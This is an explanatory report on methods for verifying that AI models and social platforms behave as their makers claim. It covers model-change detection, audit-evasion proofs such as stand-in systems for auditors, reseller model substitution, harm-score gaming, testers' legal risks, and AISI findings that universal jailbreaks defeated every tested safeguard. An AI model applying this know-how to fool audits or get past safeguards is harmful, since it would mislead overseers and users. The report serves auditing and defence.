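Repeating a full safety test every week is expensive, so researchers have developed cheap ways to detect that a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses through which programs reach a model, over more than four months. The researchers recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first words and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details, though Nebius AI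 said it makes changes regularly. The checks cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for an earlier method. However, many providers don't reveal the probabilities the checks need.

The method that Chauvin and colleagues developed needs only the model's answers. A language model scores the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, a token's probability is proportional to exp(score/T). If two tokens tie for the top score, each appears about half the time, even at a very low temperature. Suppose an update then raises one of the two scores by just 0.01:

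| Temperature | Chance of the favoured token, out of the two |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% |

At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model therefore turns an even split into nearly the same answer every time.

To find such ties, the researchers send many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep any that produce different answers. Three tries reveal a two-way tie 75% of the time. Later they send the same inputs again. If an input still had a two-way tie, ten identical answers would occur by chance once in 512 attempts, so getting them strongly suggests the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints and easily found suitable inputs for most of them. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only a model's answers.

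The alarm doesn't show what changed, and the cause could be as harmless as a different chip. It can also fail to go off when a safeguard outside the model changes, such as a parental alert. Consumer apps generally don't let users set the temperature, so testing them requires a cruder method. *You've Changed* (2025) compares older and newer answers on features such as word count and the share of long words. If someone had collected ChatGPT's answers to a fixed set of prompts every day from July 2026, this comparison could have shown whether its answers got shorter before the teen mode launched.

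## How a company can pass a test while users stay unprotected

A company can pass a test while leaving users unprotected by giving testers a different system from the one ordinary users get. This is harder to detect than a change that reaches everybody, because repeated tests keep giving the same reassuring result. A company can also lower the score a test measures without reducing the harm, or fix only the cases it expects testers to try. Researchers have proved that all three methods are possible. There is much less evidence that companies have used them on purpose, and some of the suspicious cases have innocent explanations.

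### Different answers for testers

The clearest documented case comes from taxi regulation. Uber started operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014. The city considered this illegal, and transport officers ordered rides to catch the company. Uber's Greyball software cancelled their rides or showed them phantom cars that never arrived. The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball* (2017) quotes the city's finding that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and denied 29 ride requests in two weeks. In March 2017, Uber said it would stop using the tool against officials.

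Uber had to work out which customers were officials, but a company that runs a special interface for auditors already knows which queries come from them. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove that an auditor who sees only such an interface cannot detect when a compliant system is answering in place of the one users get. They write about tests for discrimination, but the argument applies to any test that turns a set of answers into a pass or a fail.

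Suppose a regulator sends 200 crisis messages to a chatbot company's audit interface, and the company passes if at least 190 answers name a crisis resource (these figures are invented). The company knows this rule and sees the messages before it answers.

1. If the production system meets the rule, the company can use it and pass honestly.
2. If the production system fails, the company looks for a set of answers that would pass. If no such set existed, every company would fail and the test would be useless.
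3. If a passing set exists, the company sends it to the regulator and leaves the production system unchanged.
4. An honest company whose real product gives those same answers would send the regulator exactly the same text. Any method that looks only at the answers must treat the two companies alike, so it cannot accuse the dishonest one without also accusing the honest one.

Sending 200,000 messages would not help, because the same proof applies. But the proof holds only if the regulator has no other information. A former employee's documents or a few answers from the public app could expose the stand-in.

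### Comparing two sources

As a remedy, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the audit interface with a source that the company cannot tailor to the auditor, such as the public website. The two rarely match perfectly. In one of their examples, a hiring tool's audit interface records each applicant's gender, while the public application form shows only a name. The auditor guesses the gender from the last letter of the first name, which is right for 94.2% of the French names in their data. The other 5.8% can produce mismatches even if the company is honest.

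If the mapping between the sources has an error rate e, and the company has altered a share γ of its yes-or-no answers, the expected share of mismatches is

γ × (1 − e) + (1 − γ) × e.

If 20% of answers are altered and the mapping has an error rate of 5.8%, the expected mismatch rate is 0.2 × 0.942 + 0.8 × 0.058, or about 23.5%. The first term is the share of answers that are altered and exposed by a correct mapping. The second is the share that are honest but look altered because of a mapping error. In 127 comparisons, the auditor should therefore expect about 30 mismatches from the manipulating company and about 7 from an honest one.

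The auditor also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. An honest company would produce 13 or more mismatches only about 3% of the time, so 13 is a reasonable choice:

| Share of answers altered | Expected mismatches in 127 comparisons | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3% |
| 5% | 13 | 54% |
| 10% | 19 | 94% |
| 20% | 30 | over 99.9% |

These figures assume the altered answers are spread evenly over the comparisons. In the paper's simulation, the company altered only answers about women, and a test with 127 comparisons detected the changes about 70% of the time.

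The auditor must measure the mapping's error rate without the company's help. If the company persuaded the auditor that the mapping was wrong 23.5% of the time, 30 mismatches would look like ordinary mapping errors. The people collecting the answers must also be honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that manipulates an audit by colluding with an auditor.

### TikTok's research data in 2024

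In 2024, researchers found that TikTok's research interface, which lets their programs request data about public posts, gave different figures from its public website. Darius (2024), in *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*, describes collecting posts by about 400 European political parties around that year's European Parliament elections. Some of the interface's numbers looked wrong, so the team compared them with figures copied from the website. The interface greatly underreported views and shares, and it combined comments and saves into a single count. TikTok promised to fix the problems, and by July the differences were marginal.

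Whole posts can also be missing from a platform's research interface. In *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recorded everything TikTok recommended to a test account from July to November 2024, during the US election campaign. They could retrieve only about 75% of those posts through the interface. For Instagram in early 2025, the figure was about 50%. AI Forensics checked 260,000 TikTok links from volunteers for *Tiktok's Research API* and also found videos that the public could watch but researchers could not retrieve.

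None of this shows that TikTok intended to deceive anyone. Darius describes a data fault and suggests that companies have little incentive to spend engineering time on free research tools. Some of the missing Instagram posts were absent because Meta's rules excluded accounts below a minimum number of followers from its interface. Whatever the cause, a researcher who relied on either interface would have got a distorted picture.

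When two interfaces should show identical data, a mismatch shows that an interface is unreliable, but the auditor needs other evidence to show why. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues go too far in the current version of their paper when they cite the TikTok discrepancies as evidence that manipulation of audits "is not theoretical". They also argue that any such mismatch signals intentional manipulation, but TikTok's faulty view counts are a counterexample unless someone can show that the company knew about them and left them in place.

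### Why test accounts are harder to game

A tester who uses an ordinary account avoids the special interface. To give that account a substitute for what other users get, the company must first identify it among millions of others. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber did this by watching how people used its app, tracing credit card numbers to the police and drawing boundaries around municipal offices. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend that testers make themselves harder to recognize by changing their internet addresses and imitating ordinary users.

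Testers of safety features also have an advantage if a company cannot tell a test account from a real 13-year-old's, because the company can then protect the test account only by protecting the real children whose accounts resemble it. Uber could refuse a few rides without losing much, but a social platform that guessed broadly at which accounts were tests would extend the safeguard to many real users.

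Companies can easily recognise some test accounts. Few teenagers send hundreds of crisis messages in a few weeks, as the ChatGPT testers did, and a company can search its logs for any script that testers have published. But the many failures on Instagram, Snapchat and ChatGPT suggest that those companies were not giving test accounts special protection, or were doing so ineffectively.

### When the auditor knows the right answers

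An auditor without a second source can still check a company's answers against a set of examples with known correct answers, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes. A company that alters its answers to look fair will usually get more of them wrong, so an unusual number of errors is a warning sign. The set has to stay private, because a company that knows which answers the auditor expects can choose ones that look both fair and accurate.

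The researchers simulated such audits with photographs of celebrities and American census data. The company could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. Increasing the number of examples to as many as 5,000 eliminated the hidden gap in only one of four cases, the one where the model had to recognise smiles. In the other three, even models whose answers had not been altered made more mistakes, so altered answers could pass for ordinary errors.

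This method is probably less useful for safety features than for discrimination. The paper proves that the auditor cannot detect the best manipulation if the correct answers meet the standard. Correct answers can fail a fairness standard, for example when two groups have different employment rates, but a content filter that classifies every post correctly meets its standard. A private set of harmful and harmless posts would expose a stand-in that blocks everything, as the neutral ad in Amnesty International's Facebook test could have done. It would not expose a stand-in that was a much better filter than the one users get.

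### Paying for one model and getting another

A company that sells access to AI models through a developer interface can advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. The advertised model's safety results may then not apply to the model customers receive.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several tests against providers that might want to avoid detection. A provider can save money by storing a model's numbers less precisely, which is called quantisation. Software that could tell different companies' models apart about 98% of the time did no better than guessing at telling a model from its quantised version.

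A statistical test from *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the provider's answers came from a quantised substitute. They also point out that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Testing whether a provider has substituted another model for the advertised one is harder because honest providers' settings and hidden instructions also change a model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, separates the two cases by how the answers change. Settings and instructions tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute that handles only some requests produces individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. By looking for those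 answers, the method can detect a low rate of substitution with few queries, without often accusing honest providers.

The best evidence of actual substitution concerns resellers, not the companies that develop the models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three services that resell access to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They asked eight models at each reseller a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

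Four of those 11 results are less suspicious because they matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which is unlikely to save a reseller money. Some of the matches may be wrong, although the method wrongly flagged honest services only 3% of the time in a controlled check. Zhang and colleagues say their evidence doesn't establish what the operators intended and covers only three of the 17 resellers they identified.

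A correct match did not guarantee the same behaviour either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the advertised model at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's own interface. Its answers to one type of prompt designed to get around refusals scored about 0.68 for harmfulness through the resellers and 0.90 through Google. Anyone who tested the model's safety through a reseller would have got too favourable a result, even if no one was trying to fool a safety test.

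Hardware could provide stronger proof that testers and ordinary users are using the same model. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can certify which software and model are running in it. Both groups would need to receive these certificates to confirm the match. Cai and colleagues found that using such an environment reduced a server's total output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. But the provider has to offer the certificates, and they don't show whether the model is safe.

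### A lower score with the same harm

A company can also pass while showing auditors its real system, if the test measures something other than the harm. Suppose software gives every post a harm score from 0 to 1, and a regulator limits the average score of the posts a platform recommends to children. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which two versions of the same harmful post, which might differ only in wording or caption, score 0.85 and 0.10. With a limit of 0.20, a platform that showed only the second version would pass with an average of 0.10, even though every post it recommended was harmful.

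This could happen without anyone at the company planning it. If engineers tuned the recommendation system to lower the average score, the system could end up favouring low-scoring versions of harmful posts.

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group versions of the same content and give every version the highest score in its group. Both versions of the harmful post then score 0.85, so replacing one with the other no longer helps. The remedy also limits how much harmful material can get through. If H is the share of recommendations that are harmful, and every harmful post now scores at least 0.85, the average score must be at least 0.85 × H. An average of 0.20 or less therefore means that

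H ≤ 0.20 / 0.85 ≈ 23.5%.

When the auditor scores each version separately, a harmful post may score as little as 0.10, and the same calculation gives a limit of 200%, which rules out nothing. Using the group's average score, 0.475, would also remove the benefit of switching versions, but it would give a weaker limit of about 42%.

The researchers tried both rules on a simulated platform that chose the most profitable mix of posts within the 0.20 limit. All of its recommendations were harmful under separate scoring, compared with 7.4% under the highest-score rule. The posts, scores and profits were invented, so the simulation does not show how often real platforms could stay within the limit while recommending harmful posts.

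The proof assumes that the auditor publishes the groups and keeps them fixed, that all versions in a group are equally harmful, and that the company cannot add versions outside the published list. The guarantee also depends on the software giving a high score to at least one version of each harmful post. If the software scored every version of a harmful post at 0.05 or below, a platform could show only that post and still meet the limit.

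Equal harm within each group is difficult to ensure. If, hypothetically, auditors labelled 95% of versions correctly, the company could still concentrate its recommendations on the other 5%. The researchers therefore add an allowance for labelling errors to the limit, and warn against basing that allowance on an average rate of agreement between labellers. New versions probably cause more difficulty in practice, because users constantly invent captions and spellings that would not be on any published list. The auditor also needs to know what the platform really recommends, so the method does not protect against a company that shows it a stand-in.

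### Repairing only what testers look at

In December 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents about Meta's response to scam ads on Facebook and Instagram in Japan. Regulators there were upset by the ads, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify advertisers' identities. The documents show that Meta worked to make the ads "not findable", according to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which carried the Reuters story. Meta ran common searches in its public Ad Library and deleted the fraudulent ads that appeared, Identity Week reports. It later included this approach in what the documents call a "global playbook", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

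Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called this "regulatory theater", according to Carrier Management (2025). Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading.

Meta is right that a deleted ad can't cheat anyone, but deletions can look much more effective than they are. Suppose there are 1,000 scam ads and regulators' usual searches find 100 of them. If Meta deletes 90 of those, regulators see a 90% fall, but the total falls by only 9%. Data donated from ordinary users' feeds would give a better estimate, because it doesn't depend on the regulators' search terms. The Meta documents are stronger evidence of intent than the TikTok discrepancies because they describe the company's purpose.

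*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses an extreme version of this problem. After an audit, the company switches to a new model that gives the same answers to every question the auditor asked but may give different answers to everything else, so repeating the old questions can't reveal the change. The researchers prove that if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling. This is another reason to include new cases in every retest.

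Auditors can also try to hide which cases they checked. In the method from *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the company prepares answers to a long list of questions. The auditor then collects some of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. The company therefore can't repair only the cases the auditor chose, but it knows the whole list and could prepare special answers to all of it. That would take more work, and the auditor could still catch it by comparing some of the answers with those that ordinary users get.

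## Regulators, courts and the right to test

Researchers often have to break a company's rules to check what ordinary users get. Social platforms commonly forbid false identities and automated copying, so a researcher who poses as a 13-year-old or saves thousands of ads usually violates the terms of use. The company can respond by closing the researcher's accounts, cutting off access to its research tools or suing.

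### What testers risk

Criminal prosecution of outside testers looks less likely than it did in 2014, when Sandvig and colleagues worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sandvig and other researchers later challenged that law in court so they could test job sites with invented applicants. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a site's terms in this way would not be a crime under the Act. A company can still sue testers for breach of contract, and it can close their accounts without going to court.

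In August 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of Laura Edelson's team at New York University, which also cut off the team's access to the Ad Library's data service. The team ran the Ad Observatory, whose volunteers used a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook had told the researchers to stop in October 2020. It said it was protecting users' privacy under its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. An FTC official then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook interrupted the work without having to prove its privacy complaint in court.

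X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, after the centre published reports about hate speech on the platform. X accused it of scraping posts against the terms of use and of getting data through another company's tool without permission, and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. The ruling offers limited protection because Breyer objected to X seeking compensation for how advertisers reacted to the reports. A company that sued over the costs of the scraping itself might do better.

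### Protection for good-faith testing

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, and not to close their accounts. The promise about accounts matters because a tester who sends a chatbot hundreds of crisis messages looks much like someone misusing it.

In 2026, people who test AI products in the United States still have only partial protection from prosecution and lawsuits. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, and some AI companies promise not to sue over it. But a chatbot's failure to mention a crisis hotline is not a security flaw in the usual sense, so these policies may not cover someone who tests for it. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on AI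 bias and similar failures from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the platforms' control over access. The office grants exemptions every three years, so the next ones are due in 2027. Congress has not passed a general protection for AI testers.

Testing for child abuse images is a special case because a tester who produces one commits a crime in many countries. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting approved organisations run such tests.

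### Europe's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let eligible researchers study their public data. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply through a national regulator for non-public data if their project concerns a serious risk to society. Applicants for non-public data must belong to a research organisation and disclose their funding, so newsrooms generally do not qualify.

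In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly because X obstructed researchers, including through terms that forbade them to scrape even public data. X had accused the Center for Countering Digital Hate of breaking this kind of rule, but in Europe enforcing such a rule can be illegal. The Commission also faulted X's archive of ads and its blue tick, which suggested that X had verified an account even though anyone could buy the tick. In October 2025, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made public data too difficult to access.

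Cases about children have moved slowly. In 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok and Meta that covered the protection of minors. TikTok closed a separate case that year by agreeing to withdraw a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because users can easily dismiss its screen-time reminders. Similar reminders failed the 2026 audit of four platforms for the same reason. TikTok can respond to the preliminary finding before the Commission makes a decision.

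Article 37 requires the same large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. For each of the Act's duties, the auditors read policies, interview staff and check samples of records, then give a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". They can check things that no test account can, such as whether staff handled complaints as the written procedure required. But an auditor can confirm that a platform has a procedure for protecting teenagers without finding out whether strangers can still message them.

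Critics worry most about who pays the auditors. The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021 that auditors could become dependent on a few very large clients. Auditors have complained that the Act gives them few settled benchmarks. The Commission's rules require each company to tell its auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. This information is useful, but it is a poor substitute for an outside standard. For example, if a platform counts a reminder as effective whenever it appears on the screen, an auditor who accepts that definition will pass the reminder even if every teenager skips it.

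### California's reporting tools

Vague laws, like vague announcements, are hard to test against. Since January 2025, California has required social platforms to offer a "reasonably accessible" way to report child sexual abuse material and a "prominent" way to report cyberbullying. The Children's Advocacy Institute, an advocacy and research centre at the University of San Diego, tested the Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat and TikTok phone apps by hand and found that none met the standard (*Child Cruelty by Design*, 2025).

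But the law doesn't say how many taps are reasonable, so the institute set its own limit. The reporting tool had to be visible within one or two clicks of the main interface and have a clear label, such as "Report Child Sexual Abuse Material". These were the results for abuse material:

| App | Clicks to submit a report | Dedicated form |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 5 | Linked at the bottom of a list of reasons, in smaller type |
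| Facebook | 5 | Linked at the bottom of a list of reasons |
| Snapchat | 4 or 5 | None found |
| TikTok | 5 or 6 | Linked from some categories but not the most obvious one |

The click counts are the weakest part of the case. On Instagram and Facebook, a general "Report" option appears after one click on the three-dot menu, so the platforms pass only if that option counts. A court could also decide that five clicks are reasonable.

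The findings about labels are harder to answer. Instagram and Facebook tell users they can make a detailed report "if your nudes have been shared", which a child might not connect with a video of abuse or with pictures of someone else. On TikTok, someone who chooses "Youth sexual activity, solicitation, and exploitation" can file an ordinary report, but the page links to a separate form for cyberbullying instead of the one for child sexual abuse. The institute calls such obstacles deliberate, but its screenshots show only that the design is confusing, not why the companies chose it.

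The testers stopped before submitting their reports, because filing a false report of child abuse would have been wrong. They therefore couldn't check how platforms respond, which the laws also regulate. A cyberbullying report, for instance, should receive a confirmation within 36 hours. A regulator could check this by demanding the dates of real reports and replies.

### What a regulator can demand

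Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major social platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The day after the requirement took effect, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent ten platforms legal notices demanding the number of under-16 accounts they had before and after it began.

In January 2026, the commissioner reported that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. A tester using a few accounts set up for fictional children could not have produced that figure. Australia has about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had more than one account, unless the platforms also removed or restricted many adults' accounts.

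The figure doesn't show how many children the platforms missed, because they can count only the accounts they identified as children's. The commissioner acknowledged that some under-16s still had accounts and that it was too early to say whether the platforms were fully complying. The commissioner would need to survey children to estimate what share still use social media, and test accounts could show how easily a 14-year-old can register again.

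### Decoy accounts and internal documents

New Mexico combined test accounts with the power to demand evidence. State investigators used decoy accounts to pose as children aged 14 and younger, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Hit With $375 Million Verdict in New Mexico Child Safety Case*. They recorded the sexual solicitations the accounts received and how Meta responded, and the state sued Meta in 2023.

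Until then, a campaign group could have tried most of what the investigators had done. Decoy accounts can show that a child gets solicitations, but not whether an executive knew this while telling parents something else. The lawsuit gave the state access to evidence about what Meta knew. Newsday (2026) reports that jurors examined internal correspondence and heard from executives, engineers and former employees during a trial of nearly seven weeks. They considered whether specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and Meta's safety chief Antigone Davis had misled users.

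Internal documents can also reveal rules that nobody could ethically test. In a federal case against Meta, a plaintiffs' brief unsealed in November 2025 quoted testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, a former head of safety and well-being at Instagram. According to KOAA's *Unsealed court docs allege Meta knew for years about harms*, Jayakumar said Instagram did not suspend an account for prostitution and sexual solicitation until its 17th violation. An outside tester would have needed to post 17 solicitations to discover that threshold.

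The same brief offers some evidence on how often teenagers meet unwanted contact, a question Fairplay's Instagram tests left open. After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, a commentary on the brief, cites an internal Meta survey from July 2021, which found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. However, lawyers suing Meta chose which documents to quote, and Meta said the quotations were cherry-picked.

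### When a false safety claim is deception

A failed test does not in itself show that a company broke the law. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC can ask for the evidence.

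In April 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said independent testing had found 53% on general-purpose text, not much better than guessing. According to the FTC, the company had developed the software for academic writing but also sold it for ordinary web content. Workado settled and agreed not to make accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The case was unusually simple because the advertisement gave a number that testers could check.

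OpenAI's statement that a teenager "cannot use ChatGPT" during Quiet Hours is specific enough to mislead a parent, since changing the time zone got around the restriction. Most safety claims about teenagers are less exact. Wording such as "help reduce exposure" carries much less legal risk for the company. Leaving something out can also be deceptive, so a regulator could reasonably ask whether parents should have been told about the three-hour delay in alerts before relying on them.

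States have similar laws. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act forbids misleading statements about goods and services, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). In the child safety trial, Meta argued that it discloses the risks and acknowledges that some harmful material gets past its safeguards. A parent who has read such a warning is harder to mislead, but the jury still found that Meta had made false or misleading statements.

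A second New Mexico case, filed in 2021, concerned what Facebook had said about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. In September 2026, jurors found 26 of 29 statements misleading. In one of them, made after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested users' data, Facebook promised to tell people when an app misused their data. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that, according to the judge's order, Facebook notified users about only two apps out of thousands. Outsiders would have struggled to test this promise, since a user who gets no notice can't tell whether any app misused their data. The judge also found that Facebook had continued to make such promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them.

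The judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but an appeals court may reject the way the jury counted violations. The jury multiplied the number of misleading statements by their potential audience and reached almost 44 million violations. This assumes an audience of about 1.7 million people per statement, more than the 1.4 million active Facebook users New Mexico had in 2020. Meta argues that the state never showed that anyone there saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, quote the law professor Eric Goldman: "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" A challenge to the count is more likely to reduce the penalty than to overturn the finding that the statements were misleading.

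### The 2026 verdicts and the Meta settlement

None of the year's three large verdicts is final:

| Case | Result | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta, child safety | $375 million from the jury in March, $567 million more from the judge in August, and ordered product changes | Meta said in August that it would appeal |
| New Mexico against Meta, privacy and moderation claims | $25 billion in October | Appeal expected; judge still considering an independent monitor |
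| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | $3 million in damages and $3 million in recommended punitive damages in March | New trial denied in June; both companies appealed in July |

The Los Angeles verdict is the least relevant to safety claims because it concerned negligence, and a company can be negligent in designing a product without having promised anything about it. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming the woman, who said she became addicted as a child.

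In the child safety case, the judge's August order may do more than the money to make Meta's safeguards easier to check. It requires Facebook and Instagram to show screens that clearly explain the protections, and lets the state review them, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). If Meta builds the screens, testers will have a clearer description to test against.

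A separate federal trial ended within ten days, when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories on 26 August. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta will pay $12 billion, plus about $5 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under similar obligations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It must limit teenagers' use at night and, within a year, meet a set standard of accuracy in telling under-13s, teenagers and adults apart. The judge approved the deal after questioning the lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

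The settlement also meant that no more evidence would come out at that trial. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Holly Grosshans, a lawyer at Common Sense Media, welcomed the new protections but would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew.

In exchange, the states got an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, though the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. With that access, the auditor could find out how often strangers reach teenagers. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

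## Which AI laboratory commitments outsiders can check

Meta's new auditor will be able to examine records that no test account could reach. Laboratories that develop the most advanced AI models also make safety commitments about activities that outsiders cannot see, such as when they start training a model. Whether an outsider can check a commitment depends largely on whether it concerns how a released product behaves, whether a document is published or how the company conducts itself internally.

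Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described several commitments in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents them as first steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, because the classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough. It had also delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

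| Commitment | What outsiders can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Pause general release until misuse classifiers improve | Whether a new model goes on general release | Whether a model was ready to launch |
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | Nothing at the time | When the training run starts |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Nothing | When the model is finished and what staff first use it for |
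| Limit a new model's internal use while controls improve | Nothing | Which staff have access |
| Give outside evaluators "employee-like access" | What the evaluators publish | What the company withholds from them |

Anyone could see Anthropic break the release pause, because a new model would appear in its products. Outsiders would find it harder to confirm that the pause delayed a release, because laboratories release models at irregular intervals and can postpone an unannounced launch without anyone noticing. The stated reason for the pause is easier to check, because outside testers can measure whether the next model's safeguards are harder to defeat than the last one's.

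The pretraining delay leaves no such evidence for outsiders to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a pretence. That is possible, but the employee would have to know the original schedule and be willing to risk their job.

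Some news coverage confused the two delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release. In the essay, the six weeks apply to pretraining, and the release pause lasts until the classifiers improve. Anthropic never promised a January launch, so the lack of one would not break its commitment.

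The waiting period is hard to define as well as hard to observe. Amodei proposes a law that would stop companies from using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days. Under a voluntary rule, the company itself decides which models meet that threshold and which uses count as improving a successor. The second decision is needed because laboratories have long used AI for routine work such as writing code to filter data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's 14-day period is well short of what Amodei recommends.

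The length of a delay does not reliably indicate its effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continues. The group also estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress the group expects. These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they suggest that the 14-day wait could matter more, though it is the less conspicuous promise.

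### Whether misuse safeguards hold

Outsiders can test how a released model responds to dangerous requests. Much of the best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose testers pose as attackers. They look for a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that works for many kinds of malicious request. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found one in every system whose safeguards they had tested.

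In at least one case, safeguards had become much harder to defeat. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse, including weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards and more than seven hours for the newer one's.

Two systems are weak evidence for a trend, and AISI doesn't name them, so readers can't use the result to check a particular company's claims. The testers defeated the older system with a publicly known weakness and needed an unpublished attack for the newer one, so part of the difference may come from repairing a known fault. But the testers were probably improving too, and if so, the safeguards improved more than the extra hours suggest.

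Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of simulated attackers, described in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* a model that took about five hours to defeat on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company can therefore truthfully announce strong safeguards based on one subject while users can still get harmful answers on many others.

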